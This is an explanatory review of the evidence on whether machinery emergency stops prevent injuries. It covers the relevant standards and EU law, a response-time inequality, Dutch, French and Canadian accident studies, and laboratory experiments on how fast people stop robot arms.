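# How often emergency stops prevent machinery injuries: the evidence

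## What an emergency stop does and what must happen for it to work

An emergency stop is a control that a person operates to halt a machine when danger appears. The most familiar form is a red button with a mushroom-shaped head on a yellow background, and most industrial machines have at least one. The main standard on the subject, ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (International Organization for Standardization, 2015), defines the emergency stop as a function that a person triggers with a single action to avert a hazard that is arising or reduce one that already exists.

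An emergency stop differs from the normal off switch in what it does as well as in its colour. ISO requires it to work at all times, to override every other function of the machine, and to hold the machine still until someone deliberately releases the control. Releasing the control must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it. ISO also requires designers to build the function so that nobody has to think through the consequences before pressing. An operator who wonders whether a sudden halt will drop a load on a colleague may well hesitate.

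### The forms it takes

A mushroom button suits a person who stands near it and has a hand free. Where a machine could catch both hands, the European Commission, in its guide to EU machinery law, suggests a foot-operated control or a bar that another part of the body can press. Conveyors and other machines with a long danger zone usually have a pull cord, a cable that stops the machine when someone pulls it anywhere along its length. In *ISO 13850*, its summary of the standard, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) also lists handles as a permitted form and notes that a foot pedal must not have a protective cover.

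Trip bars are common on machines that draw material in, such as rubber mills, which squeeze raw rubber between two heavy rollers. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) describes two kinds of bar for these mills. One is a pressure-sensitive bar across the front, at body height, which stops the mill if the operator trips, loses balance or gets pulled toward the rollers and presses against it. The other is a rod above the rollers, which works only if the operator pushes it by hand, so OSHA treats its position as critical. The rod is fully an emergency stop, but the body bar is a borderline case because it can stop the mill without the operator deciding to stop it. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* lists both kinds of bar alongside photoelectric sensors.

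Workers can carry some emergency stops with them. A teach pendant, the hand-held control a worker uses to program a robot while standing near it, normally has its own stop button, so the button is already in the worker's hands. But the European Commission warns that pendants and remote controls in general let people run a machine from a spot where it can crush them. In *What is an emergency stop?* (2023), published in the trade magazine Control Design, Mark Eitzman, a safety manager at an Ohio engineering firm, proposes wireless stops that maintenance staff would wear when they look for faults on live equipment.

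Some emergency stops cut the power immediately and let the machine coast to a stop, while others use the power to brake the machine and cut it only once the machine has stopped. According to Control Design, powered braking stops a heavy spinning load sooner. It can also slow a machine gently where an abrupt stop would tip its load over.

### Guards, interlocks, protective stops and lockout

Factories use several other safety measures that an outsider could confuse with an emergency stop. A guard is a physical barrier, such as a steel cage around a drive belt, that keeps people away from moving parts. An interlock prevents a machine from running while a guard is open, so opening the guard stops the machine.

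A protective stop is a stop that a safety device triggers without a human decision. The standard example is a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening that stops the machine when a hand breaks a beam. Pressure-sensitive mats and laser scanners work on the same principle. A protective stop halts the machine just as an emergency stop does. However, the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015), a paper from its working group on machinery, states that such devices cannot count as emergency stops and that manufacturers should provide an emergency stop as well.

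Lockout means cutting a machine off from its energy sources and locking it off before anyone works on it. Typically, a maintenance worker switches off the main isolator, padlocks it and keeps the key. Pressing the emergency stop does not achieve this, even though the machine looks the same. The button usually interrupts only a control circuit and leaves the energy supply connected. For that reason, the US lockout rule excludes push buttons from its definition of an energy-isolating device, and J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices*, a safety publisher's guide to the rule, concludes that an emergency stop is not normally enough. ISO also does not count the emergency stop as a way of preventing unexpected start-up. Unexpected start-up is a common cause of serious machinery accidents, according to the European Commission, and is a particular danger during maintenance.

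An emergency stop depends on a person doing the right thing while the emergency is already under way. A guard, an interlock or a light curtain protects workers even if they notice nothing. Lockout also depends on the worker, but the worker does it calmly, before any danger exists.

### The time inequality

Suppose a conveyor belt snags a worker's glove. For the emergency stop to work, someone must notice the danger, decide to stop the machine, and reach the control with a hand or another part of the body. The machine must then come to rest, which takes time because its moving parts have momentum.

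The response time runs from the start of the danger to the moment when someone operates the stop. It therefore includes noticing, deciding and reaching, and the reach time is the part of it that the person spends moving the hand or body to the control. The run-down time runs from operating the stop to the machine standing still. Against these stands the time to harm, which runs from the start of the danger to the injury. An emergency stop prevents contact with moving parts only if

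**noticing + deciding + reaching + run-down < time to harm**

OSHA applies the same condition to the rubber mill's bar, which has to stop the machine before any part of the worker's body reaches the danger area.

For example, suppose the belt moves at half a metre per second and carries the gloved hand toward a roller one metre away. The hand will reach the roller in two seconds. The worker takes half a second to notice the pull, half a second to decide, and one second to find the button with the free hand. The worker therefore hits the button just as the other hand reaches the roller, and the belt takes one more second to run down, for a total of three seconds.

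Several changes could reverse this outcome. If the belt ran at half the speed, the time to harm would be four seconds, and the same worker with the same button would win with a second to spare. Alternatively, the factory could leave the speed alone, string a pull cord beside the worker and fit a better brake. If reaching then took a quarter of a second and run-down half a second, the total would fall to 1.75 seconds, just inside the limit. (Braking also helps in a smaller way, since a belt that is already slowing takes longer to cover the last few centimetres and so stretches the time to harm a little.)

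Other changes would make the stop useless. If the roller were only 20 centimetres away, the hand would reach it in 0.4 seconds, before the worker had noticed anything, and even a brake that worked instantly would not help. If a machine takes longer to run down than it takes to injure someone, even pressing the stop immediately will not prevent the injury. These figures are invented to keep the addition simple, and measured response times and run-down times vary widely with the person, the task and the machine.

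The inequality also covers cases in which one of the steps never finishes. This happens when nobody sees the accident, when the machine has caught the arms of the only person who could press the button, or when a fault has disabled the button. The sum is then infinite, and the stop fails however slow the machine is.

### A supplement to guarding

Safety engineers rank emergency stops low among protective measures, which makes sense given how much has to go right. ISO classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers to use it in place of safeguarding. The European Commission writes that an emergency stop "does not itself provide protection". In its advice to employers, *Introduction to machinery safety*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) puts guards first, with light beams and pressure mats where other guards are impractical, and mentions emergency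 stops only afterwards, among other control measures.

The inequality explains this order. A fixed guard keeps the hand away from the roller, so stopping time doesn't matter. A light curtain still has to stop the machine before the hand reaches the danger, but the process is shorter and far more predictable because nobody has to notice the problem, decide to act and reach for a button. An engineer can measure the remaining delays in advance and place the curtain far enough from the danger to allow for them, but can't measure in advance how long a startled person will take to react.

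EU law takes the same position. Section 1.2.4.3 of Annex I to the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) requires manufacturers to fit emergency stops "to enable actual or impending danger to be averted". It exempts portable hand-held and hand-guided machinery, and also any machine that an emergency stop would make no safer, either because the machine would not halt any sooner or because the stop would not help people take the special precautions that the danger calls for. The European Commission gives the example of a machine that would topple or break apart if it stopped much faster than its normal stop control stops it. On all other machinery, the Directive accepts the emergency stop only as "a back-up to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament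 and of the Council* (2023), which replaces the Directive from 20 January 2027, keeps the exemptions and the back-up rule almost word for word in section 1.2.4.3 of its Annex III and extends both to products related to machinery. Both laws require light curtains and similar devices to ensure that "persons cannot reach moving parts while the parts are moving", whereas an emergency stop need only act "as quickly as possible".

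### Three results of pressing the stop

The inequality determines whether the machine touches the person. But a stop that comes too late to prevent contact may still help, so there are three results to distinguish.

An emergency stop prevents contact when the machine stops before any part of the body reaches the moving parts. For example, a worker whose glove is caught in a conveyor pulls it free and goes back to work.

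*Injury limited after contact.* The stop comes too late to prevent the injury but early enough to make it less severe. In the conveyor example, the worker was one second too slow. A belt that slows evenly from half a metre per second travels another 25 centimetres in that second, so the roller may draw in the hand and part of the forearm. Without the stop, the belt would have kept pulling. How much a late stop reduces the injury depends on how the machine injures. Rollers injure gradually, over seconds, while a press that closes once may do all of its damage at first contact.

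After a machine has caught and injured someone, an emergency stop can prevent further injury by keeping the machine from pulling the person in further or starting another cycle while others come to help. Very often a colleague has to press it. The time limit is much looser in this case, since pressing the stop can still help a minute after the accident. But stopping the machine does not free the person, and stationary rollers can keep crushing an arm. The European Commission therefore asks that, where necessary, the emergency stop open the places where a machine can trap someone, or at least allow people to open them. ISO adds that the stop must not interfere with functions that release trapped people.

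People who say that emergency stops "prevent injuries" usually don't distinguish between these results. In its summary of the standard, ANSI cites 312 fatal injuries in US manufacturing in 2013 and comments that in many of these cases an emergency stop "could have put an instant end to danger", but it does not estimate how many. Ending the danger might not have prevented the death, because the fatal contact may have happened before anyone could press the button, and a heavy machine does not stop instantly. ANSI later acknowledges that switching a machine off does not remove the hazards of trapping and entanglement.

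The number of injuries that emergency stops prevent depends on what "prevent" means. Suppose a worker loses two fingers in a pair of rollers, and a colleague saves the rest of the hand by quickly triggering the emergency stop. The stop worked if "prevent" includes making an injury less severe, but it failed if the word means that no contact occurs.

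## What accident records show about how often emergency stops help

Several countries keep detailed files on serious machinery accidents, but these files can't show how often emergency stops prevent injuries. A file exists only where a machine hurt someone, so a count of the accidents that someone prevented by pressing the stop in time would be zero however good the stops were.

### Why successful stops leave no record

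In a hypothetical factory, conveyors snag a worker's glove or sleeve 100 times a year. In 80 cases, someone presses the emergency stop in time and the worker pulls free unhurt. In the other 20, someone presses it too late or nobody presses it, and the conveyor injures the worker. The emergency stop therefore prevents injury in 80% of snags.

The factory's injury file has 20 entries, all for accidents in which an emergency stop failed to prevent an injury. The 80 cases in which a stop worked are missing because nobody fills in an injury form when only a glove is torn. A researcher who read only the file would therefore see an apparent success rate of zero. If the factory removed all its emergency stops, the file would grow to 100 entries, but each entry would look much like the old ones.

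To work out what the stops achieve, the researcher needs this sum:

**prevention rate = 1 − (injuries ÷ dangerous events)**

The injury file records the 20 injuries but not the total of 100 dangerous events, so the 80% figure can't be calculated from the file alone.

Stops that limit an injury after contact are more likely to appear in the file. Suppose that in 4 of the 20 accidents a late stop saved part of the worker's hand. The researcher could then correctly report that emergency stops helped in 20% of the accidents in the file, even though they helped in 84 of the factory's 100 snags.

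Even these partial successes go unrecorded if the stop limits the injury enough, because most accident databases include only serious injuries. Dutch employers must report an accident if it kills someone, injures someone permanently or puts someone in hospital, so they need not report one in which a stop turned a likely amputation into a bruise. Bellamy, Manuel and Oh (2014), in *Investigated Serious Occupational Accidents in The Netherlands, 1998–2009*, estimate that reportable accidents make up about 1% of all occupational accidents in the country.

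Bellamy and colleagues' database covers 23,030 serious accidents that the Dutch Labour Inspectorate investigated between 1998 and 2009. It can record both the safety measures that failed and the ones that worked, but Bellamy and colleagues write that the investigations almost always identified failures. The few recorded successes mostly concern first aid and other emergency actions after the accident.

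### The Dutch study of 100 accidents

*Van gewenning naar herkenning* ("from habituation to recognition"), report 2018-0172 from RIVM, the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment, comes closest to a direct count. Van Kampen, Sol and colleagues (2019) randomly selected 100 of 399 serious accidents from 2015 and 2016 in which, according to the labour inspector, the victim had touched the moving parts of a machine. They read the inspectors' reports, forms and witness statements, and asked for each accident whether the emergency stop was available and within reach, whether anyone used it, and whether it plausibly limited the harm.

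They report the following counts:

- In 67 accidents, the emergency stop would probably have made little difference, either to whether the accident happened or to the injury. The contact with the moving parts was too short, as in the accidents with saws.
- In 4 accidents, the emergency stop was out of reach. It might have helped in 2 of them.
- In 5 accidents, someone used the emergency stop and it probably limited the injury.

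About a quarter of the accidents (24 to 26) do not appear in these counts. The number is uncertain because the two out-of-reach stops that would not have helped may also be among the 67. The report does not explain whether the machines in these accidents lacked an emergency stop, whether nobody pressed it, or whether the files had too little detail to tell.

The 5 successes in 100 accidents do not measure how often emergency stops work, because the researchers chose only accidents that ended in contact and a serious injury. This excluded any case in which a stop prevented contact. In all 5 successes, the stop limited the injury after contact. The report does not give the number of times someone pressed the stop and it made no difference, so we also cannot calculate how often a late press limits an injury.

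The 67 accidents are more informative, because they put an upper limit on what better emergency stops could achieve. If the researchers judged the cases correctly, even a perfect emergency stop on every machine, within easy reach of an alert colleague, would have made a real difference in at most 33 of the 100 accidents. The selection problem does not affect this limit, which concerns only the serious injuries that still happen despite the stops already in place. An employer who wants to reduce those injuries will mostly need other measures, such as guards.

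But the 67 accidents do not show that emergency stops are useless against two-thirds of machine hazards. To illustrate why, suppose the invented factory also has a saw that cuts someone 20 times a year, always too fast for an emergency stop to help. The conveyors still snag 100 workers a year. The table shows which injuries would be recorded if the conveyor stops never worked, worked 80% of the time, or worked 95% of the time.

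| Conveyor snags that the stop prevents from causing injury | Conveyor injuries in the file | Saw injuries in the file | Share of the file where no stop could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 80 of 100 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 95 of 100 | 5 | 20 | 80% |

When emergency stops work well, they prevent slow accidents, so a larger share of the recorded accidents are fast ones and the stops look less useful. A figure like 67 in 100 could therefore come from a country where emergency stops prevent almost nothing, or from one where they prevent most of the injuries that anyone could prevent by stopping a machine by hand.

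The machines in the Dutch sample fit the explanation that contact was often too short. Fixed circular saws accounted for 18 accidents and portable saws for 6, so at least 43 of the 67 accidents involved other machines. Another 12 accidents in the sample involved drilling, planing and milling machines, and 7 involved moulding presses. Fingers were by far the most commonly injured body part. Of the 100 victims, 83 injured their fingers, and 64 lost all or part of at least one. None of the victims died, so the study provides no evidence on how often emergency stops prevent deaths.

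Two of the accidents show how much their speed varied. In one, a worker removing a shaped metal plate from a press accidentally touched the foot switch, which brought the upper die down on the worker's finger. In the other, a cleaner was holding a cloth against a running conveyor when the belt caught it, pulled the cleaner in and broke the cleaner's arm in three places. The report does not include its assessment of the emergency stop for either accident. A colleague standing next to a stop button might have shortened the second accident but could hardly have done anything about the first.

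The counts are somewhat uncertain because they rest on judgements about what would have happened otherwise. The researchers based these judgements on documents that inspectors wrote for another purpose, mainly to establish the facts and find out whether the employer had broken the law. Some files contain much more detail than others. The researchers discussed unclear cases and checked the coding afterwards, but they do not report how often two of them agreed.

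The 67 is probably more reliable than the 5. An analyst needs little information to conclude that a saw cut was over before anyone could have reached a button. Showing that a stop saved part of someone's hand requires knowing who pressed it, when, and what the machine would have done next. An inspector with no legal reason to ask may not have recorded those details.

With a random sample of 100, the true share of accidents in which the stop limited the injury could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and the share in which it would have made little difference could be anywhere from about 57% to 75%. Van Kampen and colleagues warn that their sample is too small for general statistics about Dutch accidents, and that employers do not report every accident they should. However, the sample resembles the much larger set of machine accidents from 1998 to 2014. Men made up 90% of the victims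 in the sample and about 92% in the larger set, and 68% of victims in the sample had permanent injuries, compared with about 73% in the larger set.

### The larger Dutch database

RIVM has a larger sample in its accident database, Storybuilder, which covers tens of thousands of accidents. RIVM's 2015 factsheet, *Contact met bewegende delen van een machine*, summarises the 5,094 accidents between 1998 and 2009 in which someone touched the moving parts of a machine. Of the 5,098 victims, 72 died and 3,794 suffered permanent injuries.

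Most of the accidents (58%) happened while someone was operating the machine. Another 16% happened while someone was freeing or unblocking it, 11% during cleaning and 9% during maintenance.

The factsheet also lists the preventive measures that failed most often. A physical guard was missing or ineffective in 94% of the accidents. In 51%, the victims lost control of their movements or did not realise they were in the danger zone, and in 21% someone knowingly ignored the danger zone. (More than one measure can fail in the same accident, so the percentages overlap.) In 47% of the guard failures, the employer had not provided a guard, and in 28% there was a guard but the worker did not use it properly.

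The factsheet has no such figure for emergency stops. RIVM mentions them only as an example of a measure that limits the consequences of an accident, and its ranking covers only measures that prevent accidents. The 100-accident study added its own questions about emergency stops because the standard Storybuilder analysis did not record that information.

Machines rarely injure people who are behind a working guard, so the accidents that remain are mostly ones where the guard was missing or ineffective. This explains the 94% figure for guards, which people in machine safety don't treat as evidence against guards. A high count of failed emergency stops would deserve the same caution.

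The way the database models accidents adds another difficulty. Storybuilder uses bow-tie diagrams, in which the middle is the moment when things go wrong. For these accidents, that is contact with the moving parts. The causes and the measures that should have prevented contact are on the left, and the consequences and the measures that could have limited them are on the right. RIVM puts the emergency stop on the right, which is reasonable for a stop that someone presses after contact. But if someone presses it early enough to prevent contact, the event in the middle never happens, and the case doesn't enter the database.

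Trends over time also do not show how often emergency stops help. Bellamy and colleagues found that the number of victims of serious accidents of all kinds fell by about 49 a year between 1998 and 2009, and that contact with moving machine parts was among the types of accident that became less common. Better emergency stops could have contributed, but Bellamy and colleagues could not easily tie the decline to any particular regulation or action, even though the Netherlands had tried many ways of reducing accidents in those years. Any effect of emergency stops alone would be even harder to isolate.

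### What a risk model can add

Besides counting accidents, researchers can use a risk model to estimate how much each safety measure changes the chance of injury. Aneziris, Papazoglou and colleagues built such a model for the Dutch government, described in *Quantification of occupational risk owing to contact with moving parts of machines* (2013). They identified the relevant safety measures from 766 reported accidents from 1998 to 2000 and arranged the measures in a bow-tie diagram. They then calculated the risk of death, permanent injury and non-permanent injury for people who operate, maintain, clean or clear machines.

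They also calculated two indices for the measures in the model. In general, an index of risk increase shows how much risk would rise without a measure, and an index of risk decrease shows how much it would fall if the measure were always in place and working. An index of this kind for the emergency stop would come close to measuring how much emergency stops help, but the paper's abstract gives no such index and does not mention emergency stops.

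The modellers could not have calculated such an index from the 766 accidents alone anyway, just as the 80% could not be calculated from the invented factory's file, because they also needed to know how much dangerous work people do without getting hurt. Aneziris, de Baedts and colleagues (2008), in *The quantification of occupational risk*, explain how the wider Dutch project dealt with this. They analysed about 9,000 accidents of all types and, in 2006 and 2007, surveyed Dutch workers. One survey covered how much people are exposed to risky activities, such as climbing a ladder or working with a machine. Another covered the conditions, such as whether the machine had a guard. They calculated risk by dividing the accident figures by the survey figures.

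The same method could in principle work for emergency stops. If, to use invented figures, machines with a stop within reach injured 6 people per million hours of work and otherwise identical machines without one injured 10, the stops would be preventing 40% of the injuries that would otherwise occur. The difference between the two rates would measure the stops' effect, so nobody would have to find and count the injuries they prevented.

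Some of the difference between 6 and 10 might have nothing to do with the stop, because machines without a reachable stop probably differ in other ways too. They may be older, for example, and have poorer guards. The 40% would be a share of all injuries, including those from saws and other hazards too fast for any stop, so it also would not show how often a stop works when someone presses it in an emergency. A stop could work nearly every time someone pressed it and still prevent few injuries, if people rarely had the chance to press it.

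### French and Canadian reviews

France's EPICEA database records fatal, serious and otherwise instructive accidents. Safety engineers and inspectors from the regional health insurance funds write the files after visiting the scene. Dei Svaldi and Charpentier (2004), in *Une étude des accidents en automatisme*, searched the database for accidents with automated machinery between 1985 and 2000. Their keyword search produced about 3,000 files, and they kept 457 after reading them. Of these accidents, 16% were fatal, and another 60% led to an amputation or a hospital stay.

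For each accident, EPICEA records the main protection, if any, that was supposed to protect the victim from that particular accident. Dei Svaldi and Charpentier group the answers as follows:

| Main protection in place | Share of the 457 accidents |
|---|---|
| Guards, light curtains and other devices that protect everyone nearby | 45% |
| None | 32% |
| Emergency stops, lockout and other safety devices or arrangements | 20% |
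| Personal protection, such as gloves | 3% |

Later publications repeat the 20% figure, sometimes citing a 2005 paper by Charpentier on the same 457 accidents. That figure also covers lockout and floor coverings, so the share for emergency stops alone must be lower. A more detailed chart in the study ranks the emergency stop third among all protections, behind fixed guards and movable guards with an interlock but ahead of light curtains and similar devices. That ranking and the study's percentages for those other protections put the emergency stop at between about 6% and 14% of the accidents.

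Even an exact count of accidents on machines with emergency stops would not distinguish between cases where nobody pressed the stop, cases where someone pressed it too late, and cases where pressing it after contact saved the victim's life.

In the study, emergency stops appear more often in the automation accidents than in EPICEA as a whole. This is more likely because automated machines have more protection of most kinds than because emergency stops cause accidents. Of all accidents in the database, 68% involved no protection at all, compared with 32% of the automation accidents.

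Dei Svaldi and Charpentier also looked at why protections failed. Someone had disabled the protection in 21% of the failures and temporarily disabled it in another 8%. In 12%, the worker had not worn or used the protection. The machine's stopping delay accounted for only 1%.

That 1% is a poor measure of how much run-down time matters for emergency stops, because the list covers every kind of protection, including gloves and fixed guards, whose failures run-down time cannot explain. Where nobody pressed the emergency stop, the investigator also had no reason to blame run-down time, even if the machine would have stopped too slowly anyway.

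By the French study's most optimistic figure, adequate protection could have prevented nearly 90% of the accidents or made them less serious. This is compatible with the Dutch finding that an emergency stop would have made little difference in 67 of 100 accidents, because the French figure covers every kind of protection, including guards that keep hands out. The two studies used different samples and different people to judge them, so one figure cannot be subtracted from the other. But together they fit the standard view that guards can protect against many accidents that happen too fast for an emergency stop to help.

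Dei Svaldi and Charpentier caution that EPICEA does not include all accidents and so is not a statistical database. They used it to understand how accidents happen. It serves that purpose well, but it cannot show how common each kind of accident is in French industry, let alone how many accidents people prevented by pressing an emergency stop.

The Canadian evidence on this question is more limited. *Analysis and prevention of serious and fatal accidents related to moving parts of machinery* (Chinniah, 2015) covers 106 accident reports from manufacturing and processing in Quebec between 1990 and 2011. Conveyors and saws caused 32 of the accidents, and a lack of risk assessment was one of the main causes. The published summary of the results gives no count of emergency stops that someone pressed or that could have helped.

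The accidents in the Quebec reports were also the most severe, with 75 of the 106 (71%) fatal, compared with 16% in the French study and none in the Dutch sample. These differences probably reflect how each collection selects its accidents more than how dangerous machines are in each country. They are a good reason not to apply the Dutch counts to fatal accidents. The Dutch sample consists largely of finger injuries from blades and presses, and a stop might be more or less useful in fatal accidents.

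Chinniah also summarises earlier reviews from several countries, on matters such as control-system failures in Polish accidents and missing lockout in American deaths. None of the summaries includes a success rate for emergency stops. The most relevant one covers a Swedish study by Backström and Döös, who examined 76 accidents in automated production and identified four types of problem. In one type, a safeguard failed to stop all movement in the danger zone because the machine still had stored energy or momentum. An emergency stop can fail for the same reason, but the summary does not give the number of accidents in which this happened.

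### The missing prevention rate

No study up to 2026 appears to give the share of dangerous events in which an emergency stop prevented an injury, and no newer count seems to improve on the Dutch one. *Analysis of 139 serious and fatal machine accidents occurring in Quebec* (Giraud, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) extended the Canadian work to accidents between 2011 and 2015, but it too examined the causes of accidents that had happened.

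National statistics cover far more accidents but don't solve the problem. Demasy, Fièvre and Jacquetin counted 55,044 machine-related accidents in France in 2016, out of 574,478 occupational accidents. They included accidents that kept the victim off work for at least four days, and identified them by the type of machine in the accident report. This allows comparisons between machines, but a code for a slicing machine doesn't record whether anyone pressed the stop. The count also leaves out everyone who escaped unhurt, as did the invented factory's count of 20.

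Filling the gap would require a record of near misses, which a factory could make by logging every press of an emergency stop and the reason for it. The log would include the 80 successes that the injury file leaves out. But people also press emergency stops to clear a jam or switch the machine off, and counting those presses as rescues would greatly overstate how often the stops help. Even for a press in a real emergency, someone would have to judge whether the worker would otherwise have been hurt or would have pulled free in time. The log would also miss emergencies in which nobody pressed a stop, so the factory would have to combine it with the injury file.

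## Noticing the danger and deciding to press

Laboratory experiments avoid the main weakness of accident records. Researchers create the danger themselves, so they know how many dangerous events occurred and can count how many someone stopped in time. Most experiments on how quickly people press a stop button date from the 1980s and early 1990s and use industrial robots. Robots suit these experiments because workers often have to stand within reach of a robot's moving arm to program it.

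### Late responses and wrong decisions

*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) divides response time into perception, decision and movement (reaching for the button). Perception includes both seeing the robot's arm move and recognising that the movement could be dangerous. The time taken to reach the button depends on its size and its distance from the hand.

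They compare the total with the time the arm takes to reach the person. They print this time as speed divided by distance, which is a slip, since a robot twice as far away would then arrive in half the time. Helander and Karwan's longer report on the same model, *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (1987), uses the correct expression, distance divided by speed, in one passage.

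The model then splits the risk in two:

**risk of contact = chance of a late response + chance of a wrong decision**

A response is late if the arm arrives before the person could have finished responding. A decision is wrong if the person had enough time but mistook the movement for a safe one and did not press. The two cannot happen in the same event, so their probabilities can be added. If 10% of dangerous movements are too fast for the worker and the worker misjudges another 5%, the risk is 15%.

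A closer button reduces only late responses, so it doesn't help a worker who sees the arm coming but thinks it is following its program.

Helander and colleagues put perception time at 0.05 to 0.2 seconds in ordinary conditions. They expect it to be shorter when the movement is easier to make out, which depends on the arm's speed, size, direction and contrast with the background, and on how absorbed the person is in other work. They propose this curve:

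**perception time = I + K × e^−(D − D₀)**

Here D is how easy the movement is to see, and D₀ is the lowest value at which anyone could be expected to see it. I is the shortest possible perception time, perhaps 0.05 seconds, and K is the extra time needed at the threshold, perhaps 0.25 seconds. A barely visible movement would then take 0.3 seconds to perceive, and a very obvious one little more than 0.05 seconds. The formula doesn't apply below the threshold, as in Helander and Karwan's example of an operator whose back is turned to the robot.

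### The cost of a needless stop

Helander and colleagues explain the decision to press using signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a real signal from background noise. Dangerous robot movements usually look more alarming than safe ones, but the two kinds overlap, so a worker cannot always tell them apart. The worker therefore needs a threshold for how alarming a movement must look before they press the stop.

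An operator's decision whether to press the stop has four possible outcomes. Stopping a dangerous movement is a hit, and letting it continue is a miss. Stopping a safe movement is a false alarm, and letting it continue is a correct acceptance. A higher threshold for pressing leads to fewer false alarms but more misses.

According to the theory, the best threshold is:

**threshold = (safe movements ÷ dangerous movements) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)**

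Each cost is how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one. A threshold of 10 means the worker should press only if what they see is at least ten times as likely to come from a dangerous movement as from a safe one.

If a robot makes 1,000 safe movements for every dangerous one, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1. If restarting the robot becomes so much harder that a false alarm is ten times as bad as before, the threshold rises to 10. The table shows what happens if the alarm people feel follows two bell curves of equal width, one for safe movements and one for dangerous ones. The first column gives the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations.

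| Distance between dangerous and safe movements | Threshold | Dangerous movements stopped | Safe movements stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 10 | 44% | 2% |
| 3 | 1 | 93% | 7% |
| 3 | 10 | 77% | 1% |

The worker's eyesight and attention are the same in the first two rows. The share of dangerous movements that the worker stops falls from 84% to 44% only because a false alarm has worse consequences. But the lower threshold would also be impractical in a factory, since the worker would stop the robot needlessly about 160 times for every real danger. Making dangerous movements easier to recognise, as in the last two rows, reduces both missed dangers and needless stops.

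Helander and colleagues point out that managers can change the consequences of pressing or not pressing through instructions and feedback, while making dangerous movements easier to recognise takes better visibility or more skill. They warn that pressure to "keep the line moving" can make workers too reluctant to press and so cause accidents. This is a good reason for ISO's requirement that nobody should have to think through the consequences before pressing.

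In earlier experiments on other tasks, people chose less extreme thresholds than the formula gives. For example, if the formula gives a threshold of 10, someone who goes only halfway there from 1 would use 5.5. People may therefore press somewhat more readily than the formula implies when danger is rare.

The model also represents the decision as a single judgement, but many dangers develop over several seconds. A worker who waits sees more clearly what the robot is doing but has less time left to stop it. Waiting can therefore prevent a false alarm but make the response late, so the two parts of the risk are harder to separate in practice than in the equation.

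### Response times when people expect a fault

Helander and colleagues tested the timing part of their model in a pilot experiment with nine men aged 20 to 60. The men watched a robot arm move back and forth in a straight line and pressed a palm button whenever the arm went past its expected end point. In each trial the arm made 20 to 30 movements, and three of them, at random, went too far. The men had practised on two overruns beforehand.

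The experiment used arm speeds of 15, 25, 35 and 45 centimetres per second. The table gives the results that Helander and colleagues report for three of these speeds. The last column is a separate calculation of how much time would be left if the arm started 20 centimetres from a person.

| Arm speed | Average response time | Average overrun | Time left at 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | about 0.40 s | 6 cm | 0.93 s |
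| 25 cm/s | about 0.31 s | about 7.5 cm | 0.49 s |
| 45 cm/s | about 0.25 s | 10.9 cm | 0.19 s |

The men responded faster to the faster arm, probably because its movement was easier to see. But the arm still travelled further and left them less time to spare.

In a Korean experiment by other researchers, *Safe Speed Limit of Robot Arm During Teaching and Maintenance Work* (1993), people instead responded slightly more slowly as the arm got faster, though the pattern varied with the type of fault. It would therefore be unwise to count on people reacting faster to a faster robot.

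An earlier Japanese experiment had led to a speed limit. Sugimoto and colleagues (1984) asked people to press a button on a teach pendant that should have made the robot rise, but the robot moved toward them instead. They took an average of 0.53 seconds to respond.

The two 1987 accounts of this experiment differ on how participants stopped the robot. Helander and colleagues write that participants pushed a stop button, while Helander and Karwan write that they released a button they were already holding down. Helander and Karwan's description is more detailed, and if it is right, the 0.53 seconds include almost no time spent reaching for a button. Helander and Karwan also report only 11 participants, ten of them students or women and one "aged".

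The calculation behind the speed limit used the average response time plus two standard deviations, or 1.42 seconds, to allow for slow responses. At 14 centimetres per second, a robot travels 19.8 centimetres in that time. A worker who needs to see the robot's work clearly might have their face 20 to 30 centimetres away, so the robot would stop just short of it. The Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association recommended 14 centimetres per second as the automatic speed setting for programming.

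The standard deviation must have been about 0.45 seconds, almost as large as the average. This variation matters when choosing a speed limit. American and international standards at the time allowed a maximum of 25 centimetres per second, a limit Helander and colleagues call "clearly arbitrary". At that speed, a robot travels 13 centimetres in the average response time but more than 35 in 1.42 seconds, so a person with an average response would be safe but a slow one would be hit in the face.

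Even the Japanese limit leaves only 0.2 centimetres for the robot to come to rest, although Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, also counts the delays of the robot's controller and brakes. Helander and Karwan note that the limit protects people only if they try to stop the robot, so it addresses late responses but not wrong decisions.

It also assumes that workers keep their distance. In an experiment by Nagamachi, which Helander and Karwan describe, people placed themselves as close to an approaching robot arm as they thought safe. When the arm moved at 14 centimetres per second, half of them came within 1.3 centimetres, a distance it would cover in less than a tenth of a second. At 46 centimetres per second, the median distance was 19.5 centimetres, which the arm would cover in 0.42 seconds. Both times are shorter than the average response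 in Sugimoto's experiment. Helander and Karwan doubt that students in a university laboratory behave like robot operators, but the result suggests that people may lose the extra time a slow robot gives them to react by standing closer to it.

Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, looked at the conditions that make people respond later. Five students and four industrial workers watched for unexpected movements while doing another task. The robot travelled further before they stopped it when:

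- the task needed more attention
- the robot moved faster
- the movement began at the edge of their vision
- the light was very dim, at 10 lux (above 100 lux, more light made no difference).

Beauchamp also assumed 20 to 30 centimetres between face and robot, and recommended a limit of 17 centimetres per second for robots without a dead-man switch, a control that stops the machine when the worker lets go. The limit from the Korean experiment was about 25 centimetres per second. The differences between 14, 17 and 25 are not surprising, given how few people took part and how much the conditions differed.

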